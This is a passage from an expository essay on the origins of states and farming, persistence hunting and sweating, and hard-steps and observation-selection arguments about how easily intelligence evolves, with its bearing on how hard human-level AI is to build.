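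Most of those descriptions date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, long after the first states. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add tests using ancient cities, the wild relatives of crops and the exchange of plants after Columbus. Where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over roots, governments tended to develop more levels of hierarchy, which is harder to explain by a fixed feature of the landscape.

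Opie and Atkinson, in *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They placed hundreds of societies on a family tree of the world's languages and used a mathematical model to estimate which features tended to appear first. Grain farming consistently came before states and taxes. Intensive farming, with irrigation and fertiliser, was as likely to follow a state as to precede it. Societies tended to lose crops such as roots and fruit as states formed. Opie and Atkinson think that people adopted writing to record taxes, and that states then used it to maintain a steep hierarchy.

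A language tree is a rough guide to the history of institutions, because people often copy institutions from neighbours who speak an unrelated language, as the Japanese did with Chinese script. The model also estimates what past societies were like mainly from their recorded descendants. Opie and Atkinson accept that causal claims about the deep past are uncertain, although the account books of Uruk support their view of what writing was for.

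Grain was probably helpful but not essential. Hawaiian chiefs ruled a steep hierarchy of several hundred thousand people who lived on taro and sweet potatoes, and some archaeologists call their kingdoms states. The Inca grew maize, but they also freeze-dried potatoes, which kept for years, and they taxed people mostly in labour. *The Origins of States*, a newsletter article, reports that David Schönholzer and Pieter François found that crop type doesn't explain where states arose. They found that states formed sooner in rich environments that people could not easily leave.

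Early governments may also have been useful to their subjects. An interview published by the American Economic Association describes how the rivers of Mesopotamia suddenly changed course about 5,000 years ago and left some farmers without water. Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring found that governments were more likely to form where the rivers had moved away and people now had to dig canals together. Both accounts still assume that farmers had too much invested in their fields to leave.

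The case that farming was necessary is therefore much stronger than the case for writing. Every society that clearly had cities also grew crops, and nobody has described a realistic way to feed a city on wild plants and game using ancient tools and transport, though an unusually rich fishery might have been an exception. Writing was not necessary, because the Inca had cities without it, though large states seem to need records of some kind. The first cities appeared 6,000 years after farming began, so farming was not the last condition to be met, unless farmers simply needed that long to fill the land and learn to live under a government.

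## Did civilisation depend on traits such as sweating?

Farming requires a suitable body as well as the ability to plan for next year. Farmers dig, carry and thresh, often in great heat, using hands that animals such as horses and dolphins lack. Humans evolved this kind of body long before they began farming, so the features that help them farm are contingent traits, which a lineage happens to have for other reasons. If civilisation needed several of these traits at once, it could be rare even among very intelligent animals. Sweating is one of the best-studied candidates.

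### From the chase to technology

In August 1996, members of the Extropians mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology were discussing the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to develop into a civilisation that others could see across space. After someone mentioned sweat glands, Morgan (1996) recalled *The Long Stern Chase* (1986), a speculative piece in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. As he remembered it, the piece argued that sweating let humans track and chase prey for hours, whereas big cats rely on short bursts of speed. It also argued that humans learned during these chases to concentrate on a goal for hours at a time, and that this ability matters as much for technology as intelligence and hands do. Morgan admitted that the argument was "reaching".

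Biologists and anthropologists have since gathered a good deal of evidence about sweating and chasing prey, but much less about whether the chase taught people to concentrate.

### How humans keep cool

Sweat cools the body because evaporation takes up heat. A litre removes about 580 kilocalories (kcal) if all of it evaporates from the skin. Morin and Winterhalder (2024) estimate in *Ethnography and ethnohistory support the efficiency of hunting through endurance running* that a 50 kg hunter running at 10 km an hour uses 69 kcal per kilometre, or 690 an hour, and nearly all of this turns into heat. When the air is as warm as the skin, the runner therefore has to evaporate about 1.2 litres an hour to avoid overheating. People can manage this, as marathon runners can produce up to 3.7 litres of sweat an hour.

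The sweat comes from eccrine glands, which release a watery fluid. Most mammals have them only on the soles of their feet, where the moisture improves grip, according to *Differential modularity of the mammalian Engrailed 1 enhancer network*. African and Asian monkeys and all apes have them over nearly the whole body. *Repeated mutation of a developmental enhancer contributed to human thermoregulatory evolution* (Aldea, Atsuta and colleagues, 2021) reports that humans have about ten times as many per square centimetre of skin as chimpanzees or macaques, and sweat four to ten times as fast as chimpanzees in the heat. Humans also lost most of their fur, so air can reach the wet skin.

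Aldea's team looked for the genetic change behind the extra glands. In mice, a gene called *Engrailed 1* (*EN1* in humans) promotes the growth of eccrine glands, and mice without it grow none. The gene's protein has no changes unique to humans, so the team searched the surrounding DNA for enhancers, stretches that control how active a gene is. They tested 23 candidates in mouse skin. Five were active, and the team studied the one with the most human mutations. In human skin cells, the human version was 2.6 times as powerful as the chimpanzee version. When the team changed ten human DNA letters back to their ancestral form, the difference disappeared. Blocking the enhancer in human cells cut the activity of *EN1* by about 40 per cent.

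The effect on actual glands was small. Mice that received the human enhancer grew no more glands than usual. The enhancer made a difference only after the team had disabled one of the two copies of the mouse gene, when it added about 17 per cent. Aldea and colleagues accept that other enhancers and genes may have contributed to the tenfold increase. They also couldn't date the mutations, and skin rarely fossilises, so nobody knows whether humans were already sweating heavily when they began to run. But the study suggests that heavy sweating evolved through several small improvements to something that apes already had, which makes it look less like a great stroke of luck, at least for an ape.

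### Running down an antelope

The biologist David Carrier proposed in 1984 that early humans hunted by chasing animals until they overheated. Bramble and Lieberman (2004), in *Endurance running and the evolution of Homo*, developed the idea using anatomical evidence. Early members of our genus had longer legs than their ancestors, larger joints in the lower body, an arched foot and a long Achilles tendon, which help with running more than with walking. Fossils suggest that some of these traits were present about 2 million years ago.

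*The Evolution of Endurance Running and the Tyranny of Ethnography* (Lieberman, Bramble and colleagues, 2007) explains why the method could work. Most hoofed animals cool themselves by panting, but they can't pant while galloping, so a human who keeps one galloping on a hot day can overheat it, even though it is much faster over short distances. The animal sprints away, stops in the shade, and has to sprint again when the hunter catches up. As it tires, it lets the hunter come closer each time before it flees, until it is too exhausted to run. In the Kalahari, a San hunter named Karoha ran 25 km after a kudu, a large antelope, and killed it only 1.5 km from where he had started, because it had fled in a circle.

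Sceptics objected that running uses too much energy and that anthropologists had rarely seen anyone hunt this way. Morin and Winterhalder answered the point about energy with a simple formula. The return from a hunt is

*R* = (*E* − *ct*)/*t*,

where *E* is the food energy in the animal, *c* is the energy that the hunter spends per hour and *t* is the time in hours. Suppose a hunter follows a gemsbok, another large antelope, for 40 km. Running uses only about 420 kcal more than walking, out of some 160,000 kcal of meat, but it cuts the time from ten hours to four. The return rises from about 16,000 to 40,000 kcal an hour. A runner could fail much more often than a walker and still do better.

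Morin and Winterhalder searched more than 8,000 travellers' reports, missionary accounts and other documents to find out how common it was to hunt by running animals down. They found 391 descriptions of the method from 272 places, and about 86 per cent of the descriptions dated from before 1950. Their best evidence comes from western North America, where anthropologists in the 1930s and 1940s had asked elders about a fixed list of customs. Of 141 societies, 114 had run animals down in the time of the elders' parents or grandparents. In 71 cases, the accounts had enough detail to estimate the return from the hunt, and most estimates fell within the range for other ways of hunting. Morin and Winterhalder assumed that three in four chases succeeded, and they warn that people may have recorded successful hunts more often than failures.

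That success rate may be too high. About half of the Kalahari hunts described in Liebenberg's *Persistence Hunting by Modern Hunter-Gatherers* (2006) succeeded. According to Lieberman and colleagues, even at that rate persistence hunting gave 70 per cent more meat per day than hunting with a bow. But nobody could hunt like this every day. *The fitness costs and benefits of hunter-gatherer locomotor engagement* puts a hunter's average energy use at 25.5 megajoules a day for about two days, whereas a man of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, normally uses 8 to 14.

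The new evidence also makes sweating look less important. Nearly a third of the hunts in Morin and Winterhalder's collection took place on snow, where the animal sank in and tired while the hunters often used snowshoes or skis. About 40 per cent of the hunts came from groups who lived in forests. Running animals down evidently worked well in many conditions, and heat was only one of the reasons.

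### The case against the chase

All of these hunters were modern humans, and many had equipment that *Homo erectus* lacked. The anthropologists Henry Bunn and Travis Pickering doubt that early humans hunted this way. An antelope soon runs out of sight, so the hunter has to track it. They argue that East Africa was too wooded, and its ground too hard, for people with smaller brains to do this. Bunn also points to the bones of animals that early humans butchered at Olduvai Gorge nearly 2 million years ago. He expected hunters who chased their prey to catch mostly weak animals, but only four of the 19 animals whose age he and Pickering could identify were very young or very old, according to Undark (2019). He thinks the hunters ambushed healthy adults, perhaps from trees.

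The bones are weaker evidence than they seem, because hunters who run down their prey may not choose the same animals as lions. A fat adult in its prime may overheat sooner than a thin one, and an account from Newfoundland in 1822 describes hunters who ran down stags only when the stags were fat. Morin and Winterhalder found that hunters took animals of many ages. Lieberman's team adds that ambush is dangerous without good weapons. Even modern hunters throw their spears from an average of about 8 metres, usually at an animal that is already disabled, and the oldest surviving wooden spears are only about 400,000 years old. Older spears could easily have rotted, though, so the lack of them doesn't rule out ambush.

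Long-distance running may also have helped early humans scavenge. Lieberman's team suggests that they could have seen vultures circling far away and reached the carcass at midday, when hyenas were too hot to run. The team says that we will never know for sure why the ability evolved. Early humans probably ran down some of their prey, but nobody has shown that they depended on it.

### Did hunting teach concentration?

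Morgan's second step is harder to defend. As with tool making, practice alone would not have changed later generations, so the chase could have improved human attention only if hunters who concentrated better left more descendants. That is possible, but other animals have faced similar pressure. *Exercise and cognitive function* lists hyenas, dogs, horses and wildebeest among the mammals that can run long distances. African wild dogs will follow one antelope for several kilometres, ignoring others on the way, but they do not make tools.

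Liebenberg has a better version of the idea. He argued in *The Art of Tracking* (1990) that scientific reasoning originated in tracking. When the footprints run out, a tracker has to guess where the animal went, then look for signs that confirm or refute the guess. This resembles the search through causes and effects that Yudkowsky attributes to the human brain.

However, the defenders of endurance hunting weakened this argument when they replied to Bunn. They say that *Homo erectus* could surely track, since carnivores with much smaller brains do it. Tracking that easy would have put little pressure on early humans to reason better, but if it was hard enough to train the mind, they may not have been able to do it when they began to run. The argument could still hold if they started with easy tracking on soft ground and moved on to harder tracking later, but there is no direct evidence for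 this. Other work that takes concentration, such as waiting all morning in an ambush or spending an hour thinning a hand axe, could also have rewarded patience.

Another argument links sweating directly to the brain. The Conversation's *From perspiration to world domination* compares the brain to a computer, which is useless if its cooling fails, and concludes that cooling is what really sets humans apart. *Inter-species differences in wound-healing rate* mentions a related hypothesis, that better cooling allowed the human brain to grow. But elephants live in some of the same hot places with brains more than three times as large as ours. They have almost no sweat glands and lose heat through their ears and by bathing. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours in Ice Age Europe, where overheating can't have been a constant problem.

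### Could something else have done the same job?

These examples suggest testing whether a trait was necessary for civilisation by asking whether another trait could have served the same purpose. Finding animals that have the trait but no civilisation shows only that the trait isn't sufficient. Horses, for example, sweat heavily but have no civilisation. They sweat from a different kind of gland than humans do, and their wet coats make the sweat less effective, but they still do well over long distances. Undark describes an annual 22-mile race in Wales between runners and horses with riders, which runners had won only twice in 40 years. Wales is cool, though, and the results might be different somewhere hot, such as the Kalahari.

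The table applies both tests to five traits.

| Trait | What it did for humans | What else might have done it | Animals that have it without civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy sweating | shed heat during long effort | a cooler climate, ambush, hunting at night | horses |
| Grasping hands | made and held tools | a trunk, a beak, an octopus's arms | monkeys and other apes |
| Upright walking | left the hands free to carry things | a trunk, or extra limbs | ostriches |
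| Vocal control | carried language | signs made with the hands | parrots |
| Life on land | allowed fire, and so pottery and metal | nothing known | most mammals |

Sweating was not necessary for civilisation. Its main benefit was probably that it helped our ancestors get meat through long chases, and an ape in a cooler country could have got meat by ambush or trapping. Sweating may still have mattered a great deal in our own history. If the extra meat helped to feed a growing brain, our ancestors might have stayed as they were without sweating, and some other lineage might have reached civilisation by a different route.

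Hands are closer to a requirement than sweating is. Crows can bend wire with their beaks, but it is hard to see how they could build a kiln. An elephant's trunk is strong and precise, but an elephant has only one. Civilisation probably needs a limb that can handle objects well, and primates had such limbs tens of millions of years before anyone made a tool, because they used them to climb. Upright walking then left human hands free most of the time. This didn't quickly lead to larger brains, because upright walking came at least 2 million years before the brain began to grow much.

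Sign language can substitute for speech. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a full sign language in the 1970s and 1980s, after new schools brought them together. Vocal control also shows how hard it is to separate the body from the mind. In 2016 Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues used X-ray video to study how macaques move their throats and mouths, and concluded that a monkey's vocal tract could produce understandable speech if the monkey's brain could control it.

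### Dolphins and fire

Dolphins are the best test of whether a good brain is enough without the right body and setting. A bottlenose dolphin's brain is roughly 1,600 cm³, and ours is about 1,350 cm³. Dolphins live in groups and imitate sounds. In Shark Bay, Australia, some of them wear sponges on their beaks while they search the rough seabed for fish, and they learn this mainly from their mothers. But a dolphin can't strike one stone with another or make fire under water. Undersea vents are also far too cool to melt copper, which melts at 1,085°C.

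If dolphins had minds as good as ours, they would probably still have no metal or machines, so their lack of technology doesn't show that they aren't clever enough for it. We also can't infer that they are clever enough. Dolphins are heavier than people, they use part of their brains to interpret echoes, and nobody has shown that they can reason about tools as a child does.

Fire may be less essential to cities than to industry. The definition of civilisation used here requires accumulating technology but not metal, and one could imagine a settled underwater species that farmed shellfish and stored a surplus. It is much harder to imagine that species developing engines or computers.

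Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, estimate that about one star in ten has a rocky planet where liquid water could exist on the surface, and that at most a tenth of these planets have both land and sea. Worlds with an ocean and no land, including icy moons with water under the surface, are probably far more common. If technology were equally likely to arise in either setting, the chance that a species like ours would find itself on land would be only about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. They prefer to think that we are not so unusual, which could be because technological species arise more slowly in oceans, oceans stay suitable for a shorter time, or few oceans are suitable at all.

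This gives some support to the idea that land matters, but it rests on a single civilisation. The last explanation, that most buried oceans may have no life, also has nothing to do with hands or fire. Earth's seas are a more direct comparison. They cover 71 per cent of the planet and had animals long before the land did, yet nothing living in them has built up a technology.

### Dividing up the rarity

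Forecasters who use human history need to know how much of civilisation's rarity comes from cognition and how much from everything else. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 suitable lineages ever produces a civilisation. Let *B* mean that a lineage has the right body and setting, and *C* that it develops the right cognition. If both are needed and together they are enough, then

P(civilisation) = P(*B*) × P(*C* given *B*).

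If one lineage in 100 has the right body and setting, the first factor is 1/100, and the second must be 1/10 for the product to be 1/1,000. Someone who ignored body and setting would conclude that the cognition was a one-in-1,000 accident, overestimating its rarity 100-fold.

Saying that one lineage in ten develops the cognition, whatever its body, assumes that *B* and *C* are independent, which they probably aren't. A brain that can plan a tool is of little use to an animal that can't hold one, so hands may make such a brain more likely to evolve. Suppose the cognition appears in one in ten lineages with the right body but only one in 1,000 of the rest. Civilisation still arises in one lineage in 1,000, but the cognition appears in only about one in 500, rather than one in ten.

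It is also easy to exaggerate how much civilisation depended on the human body. Humans have many peculiar features, including chins and earlobes. Treating 12 of them as requirements, each with a one-in-ten chance, would give odds of one in a trillion. Asking whether another trait could have done the same job keeps the list short. "Sweat glands" becomes "some way to get rich food" and "hands" becomes "some way to handle objects", which are much easier requirements to meet.

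The division matters for AI because a machine needs no sweat glands and doesn't have to live on dry land. If civilisation is rare mainly because few clever animals had hands and fire, that explains the rarity without making human-level AI any harder to build. But a bodily trait is still relevant to AI if it mattered because it shaped the mind. If Morgan were right that long chases gave humans their concentration, developers wouldn't need to copy the chase, but they would need another way to train a machine to pursue a goal for hours. The same applies to hands if they made planning useful. Even a one-in-ten chance per lineage wouldn't make the cognition easy to produce, since each lineage may have involved millions of years and an enormous number of animals.

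## Does our evolution show that intelligence is easy to produce?

An animal with hands that lives on dry land still needs a suitable brain, and evolution produced one without foresight or the aim of creating intelligence. This success is weaker evidence than it looks that such a brain isn't very hard to find, because anyone considering the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded. That weakens the argument, which some people make, that engineers will soon find something equivalent because they can plan.

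### From evolution to engineering

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the argument in 1976 by comparing AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects flew long before anyone built an aeroplane, so people knew that flight was possible, and he thought natural intelligence should give engineers the same confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more briefly in 2010 that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

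Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two ways of completing this reasoning. One is to rerun evolution on computers, which depends on how much computation that would take. The other, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, lets engineers use any method they like. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
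3. If producing it is not hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

It follows that engineers will probably build human-level AI before long. The argument depends on the assumption that a search of the space of possible algorithms will find, without extraordinary luck, one that produces human-level intelligence on practical hardware.

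Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence, and they grant that engineers will soon solve a problem that isn't extremely difficult. They are more careful about inferring from evolution's success that engineers can succeed too, because this requires some optimism about human ingenuity that evolution can't provide evidence for. With enough optimism, the argument from evolution becomes unnecessary, because we could expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution had failed to solve.

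Some evidence supports optimism about human-level AI. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people achieved but that were relatively hard for evolution. He treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how hard something is to engineer, since a planned search should usually need less effort than a blind one. But he also notes that evolution has huge populations and many generations, and that the advantage of planning may vary by problem. For example, nobody has built a machine that grows from a single cell and heals its own wounds, although animals have done both for more than 500 million years.

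The premise that intelligence wasn't hard for evolution looks safer, because evolution did produce it. It is actually the weakest part of the argument.

### Why success on Earth proves so little

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possible worlds. In one, simple nervous systems can improve by small steps until they reach human-level intelligence, and most planets with life eventually produce a species like ours. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces such a species. In both worlds, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors.

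Our evolution isn't straightforward evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard that was. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it doesn't affect most features of life on Earth. If echolocation were extremely hard to evolve, for example, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence in bats and dolphins is straightforward evidence that it isn't. The fact that evolution produced both echolocation and intelligence therefore doesn't show that they are about equally difficult.

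The bias also applies to everything that intelligence required. Even if complex cells or nervous systems needed great luck to evolve, all observers would still find both in their ancestry.

### Coins, rooms and planets

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in the same way. You know all this and discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

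The Self-Sampling Assumption is the rule that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, which is the group they count themselves as belonging to. Suppose that this group is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Heads would guarantee you a room among the first ten, whereas tails would give you only a one-in-100 chance of it. After you see the number, the probability of heads is therefore

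1/(1 + 1/100) = 100/101.

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Since tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, you should then consider tails 100 times as likely before you see the number. Seeing a low number multiplies the odds of heads by 100, which cancels this and makes heads and tails equally likely.

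Suppose we start out undecided between the two worlds described above. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, we should conclude that intelligence isn't hard to evolve, because the easy world contains about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as the hard one. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, we should keep believing this even if other evidence favoured the hard world by a trillion trillion to one.

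This would rescue the argument for AI, but the same rule would also require us to be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we gave the idea any chance above zero to begin with. Many people think a rule can't be right if it settles such questions with almost no evidence.

Even under this rule, intelligence can't be too easy to evolve. It took about 4.5 billion years on Earth, and we see no sign of other civilisations. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would be on a planet as old as ours, and an earlier one might have settled the Earth before we evolved. The rule therefore favours intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but takes billions of years. It also favours explanations for the absence of visible civilisations that don't make intelligence rare, such as the impossibility of travel between stars.

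The Self-Sampling Assumption on its own gives less support to the idea that intelligence is easy to produce. If our reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, all its members will find intelligence in their past whether it evolves easily or rarely, so our existence favours neither possibility. We can still learn from anything that evolved but that observers didn't need in order to exist. If echolocation evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like ours, and we thought the two equally likely, finding it here makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. For intelligence, the obvious place to look for such evidence is in animals that are not our ancestors.

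### Octopuses, crows and elephants

In convergent evolution, separate lineages evolve the same ability independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. Our lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Crows make tools and deceive rivals to protect their food stores. A review that Shulman and Bostrom cite ranks elephants with the non-human great apes, partly because elephants use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors.

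Octopuses are capable of complex learning and tool use, though our civilisation didn't depend on their having these abilities. If the abilities needed great luck to evolve from a worm, most observers would find them only in their own ancestors and close relatives. We find them in several distant branches of the evolutionary tree, so they probably didn't need much luck once the worm existed. This removes one way intelligence could have been hard to evolve and makes it somewhat more likely that it was not hard overall.

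However, similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. Chess programs beat every human player, but their methods don't easily extend to cooking or law. An octopus's brain might likewise work well up to a point but be impossible to improve further. The animals also share an inheritance that could have been lucky. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of those lineages already had. The worm's nervous system could have had a similarly useful feature that made large brains possible later. All these animals also evolved on the same planet, whose geology and climate may have been unusually favourable.

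Shulman is left with three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from simple nervous systems. Crow-level intelligence may be easy to evolve and human-level intelligence hard. Or the hard step may have been evolving the worm, whose descendants inherited neurons and wiring that could be scaled up. The third possibility would be good news for engineers, who can study simple nervous systems in living animals instead of having to reproduce their evolution.

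Anatomy gives some reason to doubt that there was a hard step between apes and people. Arold (2020), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, describes the human brain as roughly a scaled-up primate brain, which became large mainly because its rapid growth before birth continues into early infancy. He also cites an experiment in which giving mice a human-like pattern of activity in a single gene caused a primate-like increase in the cells that produce neurons. Nobody has shown that such mice think like primates, and a larger brain may need rare changes in wiring to make good use of its extra cells. But his survey makes it harder to identify a part of the brain that could have evolved only through extraordinary luck.

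Shulman and Bostrom argue that the absence of other living species at the human level need not mean that the last stage was hard, because the first species to build a civilisation may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool user and driven many species extinct, though archaeologists debate whether Neanderthals were among them. If the first species to build a civilisation usually behaves like this, most civilisations will have no equals on their own planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

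But pre-emption can't explain why the first civilisation took so long to arrive. If intelligence were very easy to evolve, we would expect it to have appeared much earlier in the Earth's history.

### Picking locks against the clock

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that our late arrival shows that we were unlikely to evolve. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning before criticising it. Evolution took about 5 billion years to produce humans, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion. Carter saw no reason why the usual pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star, so the time that intelligence typically needs is probably either much shorter than the Sun's life or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should find ourselves on a young planet. Carter concluded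 that it is much longer, so on almost all planets the star fails before intelligence evolves. On the few where intelligence does evolve, it often appears late in the time available.

He explained the long wait by hard steps, evolutionary changes expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, used an example about locks to show how such steps would look to the survivors.

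Someone has one hour to open five combination locks, one after another. The locks have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. The person tries combinations at random and doesn't remember which ones have failed. Most attempts to open all five locks run out of time, and we hear only about the successes.

| Dials on the lock | Expected time without a limit (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
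|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

In successful attempts, the two easy locks take about as long as they normally would. The other three differ a hundredfold in difficulty, but they each take nearly the same time, about a quarter of an hour, because we hear about an attempt only if all three happened to open early. Even a lock that normally took a million years would open that quickly in a successful attempt. On average, about a quarter of an hour is also left at the end.

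So the time that a sufficiently hard step took on Earth is little evidence of how hard it was. This undermines a popular argument about the origin of life. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* describes a 2002 paper which argued that the faster life began on Earth, the more probable it is elsewhere. Hanson writes in his abstract that life may be harder to start than its early appearance suggests, because a planet that has several more hard steps to pass can get through them only if life begins fairly early.

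### How many hard steps could there have been?

The same model limits the number of hard steps. Let *T* be the length of the habitable window. If a step takes τ years on average, and τ is much longer than *T*, its chance of happening within *t* years is about *t*/τ. For *n* such steps that must happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened by time *t* is about

*t*ⁿ/(*n*! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ).

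The *n*! appears because only one of the *n*! possible orders will do. We want to know how early the successful planets finish, so we divide this by the chance of finishing within the whole window, which is the same expression with *T* in place of *t*. The order and the difficulty of the steps cancel out, leaving

P(finished by *t*, given success by *T*) = (*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

Another way to picture this is to scatter *n* points at random along the window. All the steps are complete by time *t* only if every point lands before *t*, and each does so with probability *t*/*T*.

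If humans appeared after 4.4 billion years and the Earth will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, *T* is 5.5 billion years and *t*/*T* is 0.8. The table shows how the result changes with the number of hard steps, *n*. The average gap is *T*/(*n* + 1), since *n* steps divide the window into *n* + 1 parts.

| Hard steps | Chance of finishing this early or earlier | Average gap (billion years) |
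|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 0.05 |

If intelligence required seven hard steps, the chance of completing them as early as we did would be (4.4/5.5)⁷, or about 21 per cent, which agrees with the figure Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson. Any number of hard steps up to about seven is plausible, but hundreds are not, because intelligence would then almost always appear just before the window closed. Watson's (2008) best guess was about four, for which the average gap between steps matches the time Earth has left.

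The limit depends on when the Earth will become uninhabitable. Carter assumed that life had another 5 billion years, which allowed only one or two hard steps. Mills and colleagues report more recent estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. At the upper end of that range, the chance for seven steps falls from 21 to 8 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that a step can't be undone, although an asteroid could wipe out every species that had taken it. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include such disasters. If there is a long gap between steps, a disaster is likely to undo the earlier ones, so the planets that complete all the steps tend to be those where they came quickly. Earth's history could therefore include more hard steps than the simple model suggests. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect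 is small at plausible rates of disaster, because a longer wait also gives more time for the steps to happen.

For AI, the timing of the hard steps matters more than their number. If everything after the last hard step happens quickly, observers will appear soon after it, so that step could easily be recent. The others should be scattered over the whole 4.4 billion years. The human and chimpanzee lineages have been separate for about 6 million years, so each of the other steps has only about a one in 730 chance of falling within that period. If there were seven hard steps, the chance that any of the other six fell within it is about 0.8 per cent. So there has probably been at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees. Shulman extends this conclusion to the whole history of primates, but it is less secure there because the same chance over 70 million years is about 9 per cent.

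Even one hard step in our evolution could mean that intelligence is difficult to produce. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a blog post from before today's language models, suggests that designing general intelligence may be an intractable problem that evolution solved by luck. It proposes that a chimpanzee-like ancestor acquired a hard-to-evolve module, and that natural selection then quickly improved the rest of the brain around it. This fits the timing because it requires only one recent hard step. But the post gives no biological evidence for the module, and its argument from computer science is loose. As one commenter observed, a problem can become intractable as it grows and still be manageable at the size people care about. The author also admits oversimplifying the selection effect.

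### Farming, writing and language

Farming and writing almost certainly weren't both hard steps, even though they were slow to arrive by human standards. They began only about 6,000 years apart. If there were four hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given gap between consecutive steps would be that short is about one in 200,000.

Neither of them looks like a hard step on its own, because people invented each independently several times. A change with an expected wait of more than 5 billion years should not happen about ten times in a few thousand years, as farming did. The selection effect can't explain the repetition, since one origin of farming would have been enough to produce people who ask about it. The one gap in this argument is that all these farmers inherited the same human brain, which may itself have needed luck to evolve.

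Hanson (2025) draws useful distinctions between kinds of step in *Life Without Hard Steps?*. In a try-try step, a system searches a vast space for a rare solution, with the same small chance of success each year. Hard steps are try-try steps with a very long expected wait. A delay step takes a roughly fixed time, and an enabling step waits for an outside condition to change. In a try-once step, a system settles permanently into one state, which may be the wrong one. Farming looks like an enabling step, in which the climate became stable, followed by a delay step. Writing looks like a delay step that began when towns grew large.

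Spoken language is a better candidate for a hard step. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) propose in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that only two changes in the history of life were hard in a deep sense, the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language. They treat writing as a later addition that strengthens language but is not part of the hard step.

Their reason is that a code is useless without something to interpret it. DNA specifies the molecules in a cell that read it, so neither could work properly until both existed and fitted together. Prokopenko and colleagues call this an algorithmic bottleneck. It requires symbols that stand for something else, machinery that acts on them, and a loop in which the symbols help build or maintain the machinery. They argue from game theory that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck, and that slight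 deviations push a system away from it.

The dates are compatible with this proposal. The earliest claimed signs of life are about 3.7 billion years old, so the genetic code probably arose in the first fifth of the Earth's history. If language was the last hard step, the code was equally likely to appear at any time before it, and would have come that early in nearly one case in five. But the proposal is a conjecture, and nobody has measured how long either change should take. Arold thinks language could have grown out of separate abilities that other animals already have, such as young birds' ability to learn songs from adults. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language within a few years, which shows that people with modern brains can develop a new language quickly. If there was a hard step here, it was the evolution of those brains rather than the development of words and grammar.

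### Delay instead of luck

Carter ruled out that intelligence evolves fairly easily because he could not think of anything that would have held it back for so long. Mills and colleagues think that conditions on Earth did. The air contained almost no oxygen until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the planet's history. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level to live permanently in a place, and an open fire needs nearly 88 per cent. Humans therefore could not have survived for most of the Earth's history, even if their intelligence was easy to evolve.

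The paper examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Biologists usually suspect these were unlikely because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other possible reasons why each seems to have happened only once.

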